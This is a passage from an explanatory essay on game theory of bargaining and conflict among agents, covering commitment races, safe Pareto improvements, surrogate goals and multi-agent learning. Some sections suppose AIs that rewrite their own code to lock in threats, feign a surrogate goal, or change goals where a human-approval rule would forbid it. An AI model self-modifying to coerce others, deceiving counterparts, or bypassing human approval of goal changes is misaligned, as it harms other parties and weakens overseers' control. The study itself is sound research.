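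Fearon argues that fully rational leaders can disagree in this way only if they have different information. He relies on John Harsanyi's principle that rational agents with the same information should hold the same beliefs. Each side should also realise that the other may be confident because it has information the first side lacks, and both could gain by sharing information. But Harsanyi's principle amounts to assuming a common prior. If A and B have different priors, they can share everything they know and still both expect to win.

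War can also occur when the two sides agree on who would win. Suppose A can seize part of the territory and leave B to accept the loss or fight. Both know that A would win with probability 0.6, but A does not know B's cost of fighting. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the cost is 0.3 and a 40% chance that it is 0.1. If A takes 0.7, B accepts in either case. If A takes 0.9, B accepts if its cost is 0.3 and fights otherwise, so A expects

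0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

A does better on average by taking 0.9, even though this carries a 40% risk of war.

A cannot learn B's costs by asking, because B will give the answer that makes A take the least, whatever its real costs are. B can be more convincing if it does something expensive, such as mobilising troops, but only if a less determined state would be unwilling to do the same. The signal must therefore often create a risk of war itself. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states may be unable to commit to a deal, for instance when power is shifting between them.

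In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that private information can prevent worthwhile trades under any bargaining rules. In their model, a seller owns an item that a buyer may want, and each privately knows what it is worth to them. The two values are drawn independently from overlapping continuous ranges, so neither party can be sure that a trade would be worthwhile. According to the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, no procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more, provided that both parties act in their own interests, neither expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider subsidises the trade.

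A subsidy would help because it could remove the incentive to lie. Suppose the buyer pays whatever value the seller reports, and the seller receives whatever value the buyer reports. Neither can then improve their own price by lying. But if the item is worth 80 to the buyer and 30 to the seller, the buyer pays 30, the seller receives 80, and someone else has to supply the other 50. Without a subsidy, buyers understate their values, sellers overstate theirs, and some worthwhile trades fail. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, even the best procedure without a subsidy completes a trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's, which loses about 16% of the possible gains.

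The theorem and Fearon's argument both assume that agents cannot prove what they know. Software agents might be able to, by opening their records or code to inspection, and there is a strong argument that they would all choose to. Suppose B's cost of fighting could have any of several values, and B can prove the true one. If its cost is the lowest possible, B has the most to gain from proving it, because A will then demand less. A will therefore conclude that a silent B has a higher cost. This gives a B with the second-lowest cost a reason to prove it too, and the same reasoning applies to each higher cost in turn, until A takes silence to mean that B has the highest cost.

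This argument depends on B gaining from disclosure, which it doesn't in the example above. If B's cost is 0.1 and it says nothing, A takes 0.9, and B fights, expecting 0.3. If B proves its cost, A takes 0.7 and B is left with 0.3. Disclosure prevents a war that would have cost the two sides 0.2 in total, but A gets the entire benefit. B has a reason to disclose only if A will share the savings, and they may disagree about what share is fair.

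Disclosure can also destroy the advantage it reveals. Fearon notes that a state may hide its capabilities because revealing them would make it more vulnerable. Similarly, if an agent proves that it knows of a flaw in a rival's software, it may show the rival how to fix it. Other facts are hard to prove. An agent can show that it has 100 units of computing more easily than it can show that it has no more hidden elsewhere. And if it discloses all its code, it may reveal the lowest offer it would accept, and it can then expect to be offered only that much.

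### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

An agent needs a way to resist unfair offers without losing every deal in which the other side has a different idea of fairness. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) suggests a rule for a responder in the ultimatum game who considers 5 out of 10 a fair offer. The responder accepts any offer of 5 or more, and refuses lower offers just often enough that a proposer cannot expect to gain by making them. If the responder always accepted, a proposer who knew this would offer 1. If it refused every offer below 5, it would get nothing from a proposer who sincerely thought 4.99 was fair.

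If the proposer offers *q*, it keeps 10 − *q*. The responder wants the proposer to expect less than 5, so it accepts with a probability just under 5/(10 − *q*). For an offer of 4, this is just under 5/6. The table shows these limits alongside human acceptance rates from an experiment that Yudkowsky cites.

| Offer | Rule accepts just under | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects just under | People accept |
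|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 5 | 3.33 | 79% |
| 3 | 71% | 5 | 2.14 | 45% |
| 2 | 63% | 5 | 1.25 | 27% |
| 1 | 56% | 5 | 0.56 | 20% |

People punish very low offers much more severely than the rule requires. Yudkowsky suggests that this could make sense if some responders accept almost anything, because a proposer might otherwise make low offers hoping to meet one. A reason for restraint, given in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, is that a low offer may be an honest mistake.

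When both sides are sincere, the rule can waste a significant part of the gains, but not all of them. Suppose the proposer believes that keeping 6 and offering 4 is fair. The deal fails about one time in six, so the proposer expects 5 instead of 6 and the responder expects 3.33 instead of 4. Together they lose an average of 1.67 out of 10. If they disagreed by only 0.01, they would lose about 0.2%, whereas a responder that refused every unfair offer would lose everything.

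The disagreement over the data centre is larger. If A proposes 67 units for itself and 33 for B, B accepts with a probability just under 3/4, so that A expects no more than the 50 units B thinks is fair. On average, A gets about 50 units, B gets about 25 and they waste about 25. If B proposes an even split instead, A accepts with a probability just under 2/3, so each expects about 33 units and they waste about a third of the total. They could reduce the waste by agreeing in advance on a milder penalty than losing the whole deal, which is an example of a "safe Pareto improvement".

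Proposers also need protection, because a responder could refuse anything below 9 and wait for them to give in. Yudkowsky recommends offering such a responder 9 at most 55% of the time, so that its expected payoff is less than 5. *Cooperative Oracles* extends the approach to games with any number of players, each of which has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited.

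The rule works only if the responder knows what the proposer stands to gain. If the proposer has 12 to divide but convincingly claims to have 10, it can offer 5, which the responder always accepts, and keep 7. Yudkowsky also acknowledges that nobody has derived the rule from more basic principles of rational choice. He proposed it after Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can always reach the Pareto frontier without giving agents a reason to lie about their utilities. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the incentives stable while giving up as little value as possible.

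A consequentialist agent would have trouble following the rule. Once it has received an offer of 4, it would lose 4 by refusing and could not change what the proposer did. Like the owner of the stolen painting, it will give in unless its reputation is at stake, and a proposer who can predict this will offer even less. To benefit from the rule, the agent has to commit to it before the proposer decides what to offer, and the proposer has to know about the commitment.

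## Commitments made before the other agent is understood

In the ultimatum game, both the proposer and the responder can commit in advance. The proposer can, for example, make itself unable to offer more than 1 out of 10. A consequentialist responder who discovers this accepts 1, because the alternative is nothing. Each side therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done, and this contest is called a commitment race.

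### How a race starts

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo claims that consequentialists are both bullies and cowards. If he is right, an agent that commits first can largely dictate what later agents do, so every agent has a reason to commit early. But an agent that commits early knows less about the world, the other agents and bargaining itself, so its commitments are more likely to be foolish or to clash with someone else's.

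Which agent moves first depends on the order in which they learn about each other, not on which acts earlier in time. An agent that works out what a rival will insist on, and adapts to it, has moved second even if nobody has built the rival yet.

With the payoffs given earlier, one equilibrium of Chicken has each driver going straight with probability 1/12. Each driver then expects about 1.92, and they crash in one game out of 144 on average. A driver who commits to going straight before the other has chosen gets 3 and leaves the other with 1. If both commit without knowing that the other has, both get −10.

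Now suppose that each driver can throw out her steering wheel before the game, and that neither sees what the other has done until it is too late to put the wheel back. If the other driver throws hers out with probability *r*, a driver who does the same expects 3 − 13*r*. A driver who keeps her wheel expects 1 if the other has thrown hers out, and about 1.92 if not. Throwing it out is therefore better when *r* is below about 9%. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver throws out her wheel about 9% of the time, expects about 1.83, and crashes about once in 72 games. The chance to commit doubles the number of crashes and leaves both drivers worse off on average. Yet neither driver would give up that chance alone, because the other would then always throw out her wheel.

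These drivers at least have accurate beliefs about each other. Suppose instead that two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and that neither can verify the other's choice until later. If neither locks in a demand, they split the resource evenly. If only one does, the other accepts 40%. If both do, they fight and get nothing. An AI that expects the other to lock in with probability *r* gets 60(1 − *r*) on average by locking in and 50 − 10*r* by waiting, so it locks in if *r* is below 20%. If each puts *r* at 10%, both lock in and get nothing.

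Each AI could add an exception to its commitment, so that it drops its demand if it finds that the other has made an incompatible one. But a rival that knows about the exception has reason to demand more, because it knows the AI will back down. Each AI therefore does better to leave the exception out if it expects the other to see what it has committed to.

Commitments meant for protection can also clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution allows, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution allows. In the data centre example, A's request for 67 units would be reasonable by A's standard and bullying by B's. When such AIs meet years later, they end up in a war neither intended.

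Kokotajlo argues that capable agents would want to foresee this problem and choose better commitments, but that the pressure to commit early makes this harder. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take most of a growing pot or to pass. Both do well if they keep passing, but each would rather take the pot just before the other does. Reasoning backwards from the last turn, the first player takes it immediately. Similarly, agents would do better as a group if they all kept learning, but each gains by stopping slightly sooner than the rest.

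A second objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats, so AIs may not either. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI might only have to change its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, but luckily she couldn't commit to it. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against, and a reputation for giving in matters less to an agent that expects few later encounters. People do make brutal threats and fight destructive wars, especially where no government can stop them. Kokotajlo is still unsure how serious the problem is.

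A commitment also works only if the other side finds out about it. A blindfolded driver cannot see that the other has thrown out her steering wheel, so she cannot be intimidated by it. If both drivers are blindfolded, neither gains by throwing out her wheel. But putting on a blindfold is itself a commitment to ignore what the other driver does. If each driver puts one on because she expects the other to be watching and to swerve, they still crash.

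### Why updateless agents still race

An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what it now knows. An ordinary consequentialist pays a thief to return a stolen painting. But thieves who can predict that an owner will never pay have no reason to steal, so an updateless owner refuses to pay even after a theft. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so Kokotajlo expects consequentialists to want to do it as soon as possible.

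An updateless agent can always act on the commitment it would have wanted to make, but this doesn't necessarily end the race, because the agent judges policies by its early beliefs, which can be wrong. Suppose an updateless driver thinks that a share *r* of other drivers have already committed to going straight, and that the rest will read her policy and choose their best response. If her policy is to go straight whatever she learns, she expects a payoff of 3 − 13*r*. If her policy is to swerve for anyone who has committed, she expects the drivers who read it to commit too, which gives her 1. Always going straight is better if *r* is below 2/13, or about 15%.

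Two updateless drivers who both start with *r* at 5% adopt this policy and crash. They may discover beforehand that they are heading for a crash, but neither turns, because the policy is designed to ignore such discoveries. An ordinary consequentialist who learned that the other driver could not turn would swerve.

The drivers could have avoided this by learning more before they fixed their policies, but it is hard to say how much more. No real agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, so it needs time to work out game theory and what other agents' programs would do. If it stops too soon, it may settle on a foolish policy. If it continues until it knows what the others will insist on, its own policy becomes a response to theirs, and it loses the advantage of moving first. Agents that become updateless therefore no longer race to commit, but each still has a reason to stop thinking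 before the others do.

Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and he is now glad that he could not make the resolution binding. He has since suggested that an agent could study bargaining in general while avoiding thinking about what particular rivals might commit to. It could then choose a sensible policy before it knew enough about them to be coerced. This would help only if the agents took the precaution before they learned much about one another, and a rival that did not take it could still make a harmful commitment.

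### Ignoring commitments

Philosophers debated whether to ignore threats well before anyone wrote about commitment races in AI. In 1984, Derek Parfit distinguished threats, which would leave both sides worse off if carried out, from warnings, which would hurt only the person who receives them. A bank that says it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage is giving a warning, because repossession is in the bank's interest.

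Parfit imagined two people on a desert island who can each see the other's character perfectly. One becomes the kind of person who always carries out his threats, and enslaves the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The slave's best escape is to become someone who always ignores threats, because threatening such a person is pointless. This frees him, but the first man later repeats his old threat absent-mindedly to get a coconut, the former slave ignores it, and both die. Parfit concluded that it was rational to become someone who ignores threats but irrational to ignore that particular threat.

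Yudkowsky does not accept that a rational policy can require irrational acts. In his view, commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. If someone demands 6 out of 10 from him, he follows the refusal rule described earlier and accepts with a probability just under 5/6, regardless of when that person committed. He expects sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid any way of playing in which the more cunning one gets 9.

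The rule also works in Chicken. Suppose both drivers consider 2 each a fair result, and the first commits to going straight. If the second swerves with probability *s*, the first expects 3*s* − 10(1 − *s*), which is less than 2 when *s* is below 12/13. The second driver can therefore swerve about 92% of the time and still make the commitment unprofitable. She gets about 0.15 on average, which is less than the 1 she would get by always swerving but far better than the −10 she would get by never swerving. If the first driver knows that she follows this rule, he has no reason to commit, so she never has to accept the lower payoff.

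Some writers therefore consider the problem minor. A post from April 2025 is titled *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence). Kokotajlo agrees that agents who deserve to be called rational will probably cope. But he says an agent following Yudkowsky's rule is not a consequentialist in his sense, since it refuses an offer it would do better to accept. He worries that developers will build consequentialists anyway, because the standard theories of rational choice describe them. An AI might also start out as a consequentialist and get caught in a race before it learned to reason differently. Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory, because he does not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory of decision.

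The rule has another problem if the other agent committed without knowing about it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) show how this can happen even when agents can read each other's code. In their example, two people have AI assistants negotiate a meeting time, and the meeting takes place only if the assistants name the same slot.

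| Scheduling game | First person gets | Second person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both assistants name slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both assistants name slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both assistants name slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The assistants name different slots | 0 | 0 |

Each person has to choose a program before seeing the other's. A flexible program names its owner's favourite slot unless the opposing program always names the other slot, in which case it names that one too. A stubborn program always names its owner's favourite. A stubborn program gets 3 against a flexible one and 0 against another stubborn one, while accepting the other person's favourite slot gets 1 against either. Being stubborn is therefore the best choice for anyone who thinks the other program is more than one-third likely to be flexible. If both people think so, they both submit stubborn programs and there is no meeting, because although each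 program can read the other, by then neither can respond.

Suppose a driver is deciding whether to commit to going straight. He expects 80% of other drivers to swerve every time and 20% to follow Yudkowsky's rule. Committing is worth just under 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8, compared with 2 for a fair result. The rule makes threats unprofitable only against drivers who follow it, so a driver who cannot tell them apart from the others in advance will commit, leaving the rule's followers worse off. They could discourage him by swerving less often, but they would crash each time they went straight.

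The agent making the demands can also use Yudkowsky's reasoning. If one agent can refuse unfair demands to make others behave fairly, another can punish anyone who doesn't share its idea of fairness to make them adopt it. Yudkowsky would refuse to deal with such an agent on its terms, and it would gain nothing. But he would lose too, and an agent that expected most others to give in might still think the policy worth trying.

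Yudkowsky has shown that committing early need not help against an agent whose policy is known beforehand, and that the agent can ensure this without refusing every unfair demand. This counters the claim that whoever commits first must win. He has not shown that other agents will know the policy in time, or that they will expect enough agents to share it. The scheduling example proves that two agents can each maximise expected utility and still end up with nothing, but it gives no reason to think the beliefs this requires are common. Kokotajlo expects many agents to have some defence against exploitation, which would make bullying a bad strategy. He also thinks an agent that understands commitment races has a good reason to stop being a consequentialist. He expects AIs to handle these conflicts better than people do, though he regards them as one of the most important problems to work on.

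### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents may be able to make a clash less harmful without first agreeing on who should give way. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements in 2022 for this purpose. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

For example, two states that would otherwise go to war could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning the territory as the war would have. In the war described earlier, A would win with probability 0.6 and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A lottery with the same odds is worth 0.6 to A instead of 0.5, and 0.4 to B instead of 0.3. Neither has to accept a smaller share than it expected to win by fighting, but they have to agree on the odds.

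An agent that expects threats could adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to be threatened in place of what the agent originally cared about. Suppose B demands 20 units from A and threatens to damage A's equipment. If B carries out the threat, A loses 60 units and B loses 10. A gives in 70% of the time, and B carries out the threat the other 30%. On average, A loses 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 32, and B gains 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11.

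Now suppose A changes its goals so that it dislikes the deletion of a certain worthless file exactly as much as losing the equipment. B would lose only 9 by deleting the file, so it threatens to do that, and A gives in as often as before. When A refuses, B deletes the file, and A loses nothing it originally cared about. By its original goals, A now loses an average of 14 instead of 32, while B gains 11.3 instead of 11.

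A might be tempted only to pretend that it cares about the file. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* warns that the other agent may see through this and threaten the original goal. The same can happen if the change is real but looks like a trick. A is then no better or worse off than before, because it still has its original goal and responds to threats against it as usual.

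### Improvements that outsiders can check

To trust a surrogate goal, B needs to know a great deal about how A makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for safe Pareto improvements that rely only on promises others can check by watching what happens, so that courts or reputation could enforce them. In their main example, two countries dispute control of a seaway opened by melting sea ice. Each can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, either by sending its navy or by making an announcement. Announcing a claim to the disputed part is better than claiming the whole seaway, whatever the other country does, so both claim only the disputed part. The choice between the navy and an announcement is then a game of Chicken.

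The countries can improve on it by playing a "token game". Each secretly writes down "navy" or "announcement", and they reveal their answers at the same time. They have agreed beforehand which actions, or lottery over actions, they will carry out for each pair of answers.

| Choices | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
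| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The extra value comes from outcomes that the countries would never reach on their own. If both claimed the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, they would get 8 and −1. A lottery with a two-thirds chance of 8 and a one-third chance of −1 is worth 5. Reversing the chances makes it worth 2. Every token payoff equals 0.6 times the original plus 2, so the countries face the same relative incentives and should choose the same way. (The paper gives −5.5 for a clash of navies, but the figure should be −4 under its rule.) Both countries can accept this agreement even if each is confident of getting 5 and would therefore reject any fixed agreement.

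Such token games are not always available. In the version of Chicken with the two drivers, three of the four outcomes are already on the Pareto frontier, so a rescaling that leaves neither driver worse off must keep the payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 unchanged. Multiplying by a constant and adding another can do this only if it changes no payoffs, so each driver still loses 10 in a crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this kind of improvement is impossible in any two-player game where at least two different payoff pairs that the players might reach by default are already Pareto efficient.

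The difficulty of finding an improvement depends on the kind of commitment. When token outcomes can stand for lotteries, deciding whether a suitable token game exists takes time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Disarmament, in which players promise not to use certain actions, is harder. Checking whether one proposed disarmament is a safe Pareto improvement is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels, a problem for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Deciding whether any suitable disarmament exists is NP-complete, so a fast general method would also solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. These results concern the worst cases, so agents may still find improvements easily in small or simple games.

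The proofs assume that players ignore actions that are always worse than some alternative, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in labels and the scale of payoffs. Without the second assumption, a country might send its navy more often in the token game because a clash would be less terrible.

If all the players can prove what they would have done by default, a simpler option is to agree to replace any inefficient result with a better one. For example, the two drivers could agree to swerve whenever both would otherwise have gone straight. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such an improvement exists whenever the players might reach an inefficient outcome. But it is NP-hard to find one that a single player can carry out alone by changing its own action based on what it would have done.

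### Programs that renegotiate

Programs that can read each other's code could prove their defaults in this way. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe renegotiation programs, which each contain a default program and a list of replacements for inefficient outcomes. When two of these programs interact, they work out what their defaults would do against each other. If the result is inefficient and both programs propose the same replacement, they carry out that replacement. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. In the scheduling game, two stubborn defaults would lead to no meeting. If both programs replace this outcome with a meeting in slot 3, each person gets 1 instead of 0, without either default having to demand less.

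DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players never expect to lose by making their programs renegotiate, provided they are certain that nobody will punish them for it. No punishment here means that, if no renegotiation takes place, other programs respond to a renegotiation program as they would have responded to its default.

The players still have to propose the same replacement, which could recreate the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce this difficulty by letting each program name a set of replacements it would accept. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. A program can also make its set depend on the other program. Otherwise, a player who always accepted a modest outcome might end up with it even against an opponent who would have agreed to a better one.

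They can then guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff that the player gets in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game and in Chicken, this minimum is 1, so a driver who would have crashed does at least as well as if she had swerved for a committed opponent. The proof shows that each player can extend its set of acceptable replacements without expecting a lower payoff, and that when all players do this, each gets at least the minimum.

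The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The players know all the payoffs, and their programs can read each other exactly and always finish running.
- Programs that do not renegotiate treat a renegotiating program just like its default.
- If one player adds the outcomes needed for the guarantee, the other does not respond by withdrawing anything it would otherwise have accepted.
- When a player expects the same payoff either way, it chooses to accept more outcomes.

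The third assumption is plausible because the added outcomes never give the other player more than it would have got anyway, except when they raise it to its own minimum. The other player therefore gains nothing by holding out for them.

The guarantee is much weaker in some games than in others. In the data centre example, the efficient divisions give A between 50 and 100 units and B between 0 and 50, so A is guaranteed 50 and B nothing. When two AIs both demand 60% of a resource that they could divide in any way, each is guaranteed nothing, which is what they would get by fighting. Renegotiation therefore protects agents from outcomes worse than complete surrender, but does not guarantee them a share of what they were fighting over.

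More rounds of renegotiation do not necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players can improve on the previous result in every round and still finish barely above the minimum. This happens if each player expects the other to concede almost everything by the end, and so offers as little as possible until then.

### How agents could lose the option

A safe Pareto improvement leaves everyone at least as well off as they would be with the strategies they would otherwise have used, but having one available can change those strategies. Without renegotiation, a person in the scheduling game should use a stubborn program only if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other program is flexible. If the other person will always agree to fall back on slot 3, a stubborn program gets 3 against a flexible opponent and 1 against a stubborn one, so it never does worse than giving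 in. Both people may then use stubborn programs and get 1 each, whereas before, one of them might have given in and let the other have 3.

Surrogate goals create the same temptation. Once B has agreed to threaten only the worthless file, A could refuse every demand without losing anything by its original goals. If A did, B would lose 9 each time it deleted the file and gain nothing. B therefore has reason to go along with the surrogate goal only if it believes A will still give in as often as before.

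The order of events may therefore matter. If A adopts the surrogate goal first, it truly cares about the file when it decides how firmly to bargain. If A fixes its demands first, knowing that the surrogate goal will protect it later, B may suspect that A set them too high and refuse to cooperate. An agent that commits to a bargaining position too early could therefore lose the chance to use a surrogate goal, even if both sides would have benefited.

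Developers could also accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Suppose a company forbids its AI to change its goals without human approval, a sensible precaution against other dangers. The AI then could not adopt a surrogate goal during a conflict in which it cannot reach anyone who could approve the change. The company could have allowed an exception, but only if it had anticipated this situation.

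Highly capable AIs would probably discover safe Pareto improvements themselves, and would have good reason to use them, since they benefit all sides. But these AIs, or less capable ones before them, may already have made commitments that prevent this. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes how he would test AI models for behaviour and reasoning that could rule out safe Pareto improvements, and what he would count as a clear failure. It is uncertain how much such tests of current models can reveal about later ones. Training models to be more cautious could also backfire if it led them to delay the commitments that a safe Pareto improvement requires.

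## Plans that other agents' plans upset

An agent that delays committing to a plan can keep revising it as it learns more. But the other agents are revising their plans too, partly in response to what it does. A plan that was best given the agent's forecast of their behaviour can therefore fail once the agent starts to carry it out.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) classifies the ways agents harm their own interests because of what other agents do. These failures all arise because an agent has to simplify its model of the world, and it often treats other agents' behaviour as noise or assumes that none of them is hostile.

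In "accidental steering", several agents push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. Manheim's example is an ordinary biology book on Amazon whose price reached tens of millions of dollars because two pricing programs were reacting to each other. Suppose one program always charges 1% less than its rival, and the other always charges 30% more. Either rule could make sense against a rival with a steady price. Together, they multiply the price by about 1.29 each time both update, so a $100 book costs about $30 million after 50 rounds.

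Accidental steering can happen even to agents that want to cooperate. Suppose ten fleets fish a shared stock in separate regions, and the stock collapses if they catch more than 100 tonnes in total. Each fleet sees only its own waters, where catching 12 tonnes looks safe. Together they catch 120 tonnes and the stock collapses, although no fleet meant to take more than its share.

Manheim uses "coordination failure" for clashes between agents whose goals are compatible. In one of his models, agents bid for a fixed resource and receive shares in proportion to their bids, but they cannot use the resource well if they spend all their money bidding. If two agents have 10 units of money each and both bid 1, each gets half the resource and has 9 left. An agent that expects the other to bid 1 can get three-quarters by bidding 3. If both bid 3, each still gets half but has only 7 left. Manheim compares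 this to scientists who would all benefit from one another's research but sometimes spend so much effort competing for grants that the result is a net loss.

In "adversarial optimisation", one agent predicts how another will respond and deliberately arranges for that response to go wrong. For example, a trader can buy an asset to raise its price, wait for trend-following programs to buy it too, and then sell to them. Readers of the original account of the Amazon book suggested that shoppers could similarly get discounts by exploiting programs that base their prices on other quoted prices.

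Manheim expects these failures to get worse as agents become more sophisticated, because the systems they form will also become more complex, though he acknowledges that the failures seen by 2018 had done little damage. An agent that correctly foresaw the others' responses would avoid all these failures, but his argument shows that agents' models of one another will always contain errors. It does not show that those errors will do more damage over time, since agents can also learn from them.

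### When all the agents learn at once

Agents that learn do not always settle on a fixed way of acting. If two people play rock, paper, scissors and each chooses the move that would have beaten the other's last one, both will keep changing their moves.

| Round | First player | Second player | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | Second |
| 2 | Scissors | Paper | First |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | Second |
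| 4 | Paper | Rock | First |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | Second |
| 6 | Rock | Scissors | First |
| 7 | Rock | Paper | Second |

Round 7 repeats round 1, so play cycles every six rounds. The loser of each round has a good reason to switch moves, and the switch makes the other player's next forecast wrong. As with fictitious play, only the overall frequencies of their moves match the Nash equilibrium.

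More gradual learning can produce behaviour that never repeats. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied agents that keep a score *Q* for each action. After each round, an agent updates every score by the rule

new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + payoff,

where the payoff is what the action would have earned on average against the others' current strategies. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the rate at which the agent forgets. The agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β*Q*), so a higher β makes it favour high-scoring actions more strongly. This is a special case of a rule that matches reasonably well how people learn simple games.

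Even when the agents' learning rule has no randomness, their behavior can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until long-range forecasts are useless. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) found chaotic learning in small games. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011), Galla and Farmer found both cycles and chaos in two-player games with many actions and random payoffs. Sanders and colleagues extended this work to more players.

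The outcome depends on how quickly the agents forget and how far their interests conflict. Agents that forget quickly, relative to how strongly they favour high scores, settle into a single stable pattern. If agents with long memories have conflicting interests, their strategies usually cycle or become chaotic. In one chaotic run with three players, the probability of choosing a particular action varied by a factor of up to 10²⁰. Agents with long memories settle if their interests largely coincide, but where they settle depends on where they started.

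Adding players makes it harder to settle. For games with very many actions and no correlation between the players' payoffs, Sanders and colleagues calculated that *p* players settle into a single pattern only if

α/β > √(e(*p* − 1)),

where e is about 2.718. In their units, this threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.5 for 101. In games of pure conflict, two players settle as long as they forget at all, but three or more can remain chaotic even if they forget some of what they learn. For competitive games in general, the range of conditions that prevents settling grows roughly with the square root of the number of players.

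Agents can always settle by forgetting faster, but they then make less use of what they know. Once they have settled, each action's score is its payoff divided by α, so its probability is proportional to exp(payoff × β/α). When α/β is large, agents therefore barely favour better actions. If payoffs are uncorrelated, a large group can settle only if its members choose almost at random. The formulas for this case imply that, at the threshold, the probabilities of different actions typically vary around their average by about 34% with ten players and by only 10% with 101.

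These results cover one family of learning rules, applied to games with random payoffs. Real games often have more structure, such as an obvious convention or a mutual interest in stability. The researchers could simulate only small games, with at most four actions per player in five-player games, so their conclusions about large groups rest on a calculation that assumes infinitely many actions. The calculation matched the simulations better as the number of actions grew. The simulated agents do not reason about how the others learn. The Bayesian agents described earlier can converge in theory, but they need a shared oracle that no ordinary program can compute.

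Later work found that learning can fail even when agents' interests do not conflict. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards placed two agents in a small grid with two locked doors and one key. Each agent earned a small reward for opening its own door, and both earned a larger one if both doors were opened. To earn the larger reward, the first agent to use the key had to drop it for the other, but neither could tell whether the other had dropped it. All nine learning methods tested led to shared success less often than moving at random.

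According to Malenfant and Richards, the task is hard because the value of dropping the key depends on the other agent's policy, which changes as that agent learns. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help the four methods tested. One of the simpler methods succeeded when each agent also received a record of its own last action, and it became more reliable when the researchers added a correction for the other agent's influence on the shared reward. The experiment shows how learning by trial and error can fail, but it is weaker evidence about agents that can reason, because an agent that understood the puzzle would drop the key.

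### When power is shifting

Agents that plan further ahead can foresee that others will change, and that foresight can cause conflict. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell explains how two states can go to war even if each knows everything relevant about the other.

Suppose one unit of a resource is at stake in each of two periods. A declining agent is strong now, but a rising agent will be stronger in the second period. If the declining agent fights now, it has a 70% chance of winning both units, and suppose each agent loses 0.2 units by fighting. The declining agent then expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 units, and the rising agent expects 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4.

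The two agents expect a total of 1.6 from fighting, but they have 2 units to share. As in Fearon's example of the disputed territory, a range of deals would be better for both than war. For instance, the declining agent could take the whole first unit and 0.3 of the second, for a total of 1.3, leaving the rising agent with 0.7.

But by the second period, the rising agent will be strong enough to secure 0.9 by fighting. It will then have no reason to accept less, whatever it promised. The declining agent can count on at most 1 now and 0.1 later, or 1.1 in total. It expects 1.2 from fighting, so it attacks. The rising agent would have given up more of the second unit to prevent this, but it cannot commit its later self to doing so.

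Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails if power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, the amount that peace saves. Here the surplus is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. The amount the rising agent can secure by fighting goes up from 0.4 to 0.9, a shift of 0.5, which is more than the surplus. If it could secure only 0.75 in the second period, the shift would be 0.35. The declining agent could then get 1.25 by waiting and would have no reason to attack.

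Gradual shifts in power are less dangerous than sudden ones. Suppose that war permanently destroys 20% of the resources in a version of the model with infinitely many periods and very patient states. A sudden shift then causes war if it raises the rising state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. A 40-point increase would cause war if it happened all at once, but not if it happened in two steps of 20, because each step would be below that threshold.

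Power can also shift without any agent growing stronger. If attacking first is an advantage, an agent that keeps negotiating gives the other a chance to do so. With the same 20% loss, Powell's condition implies that patient states will fight if attacking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

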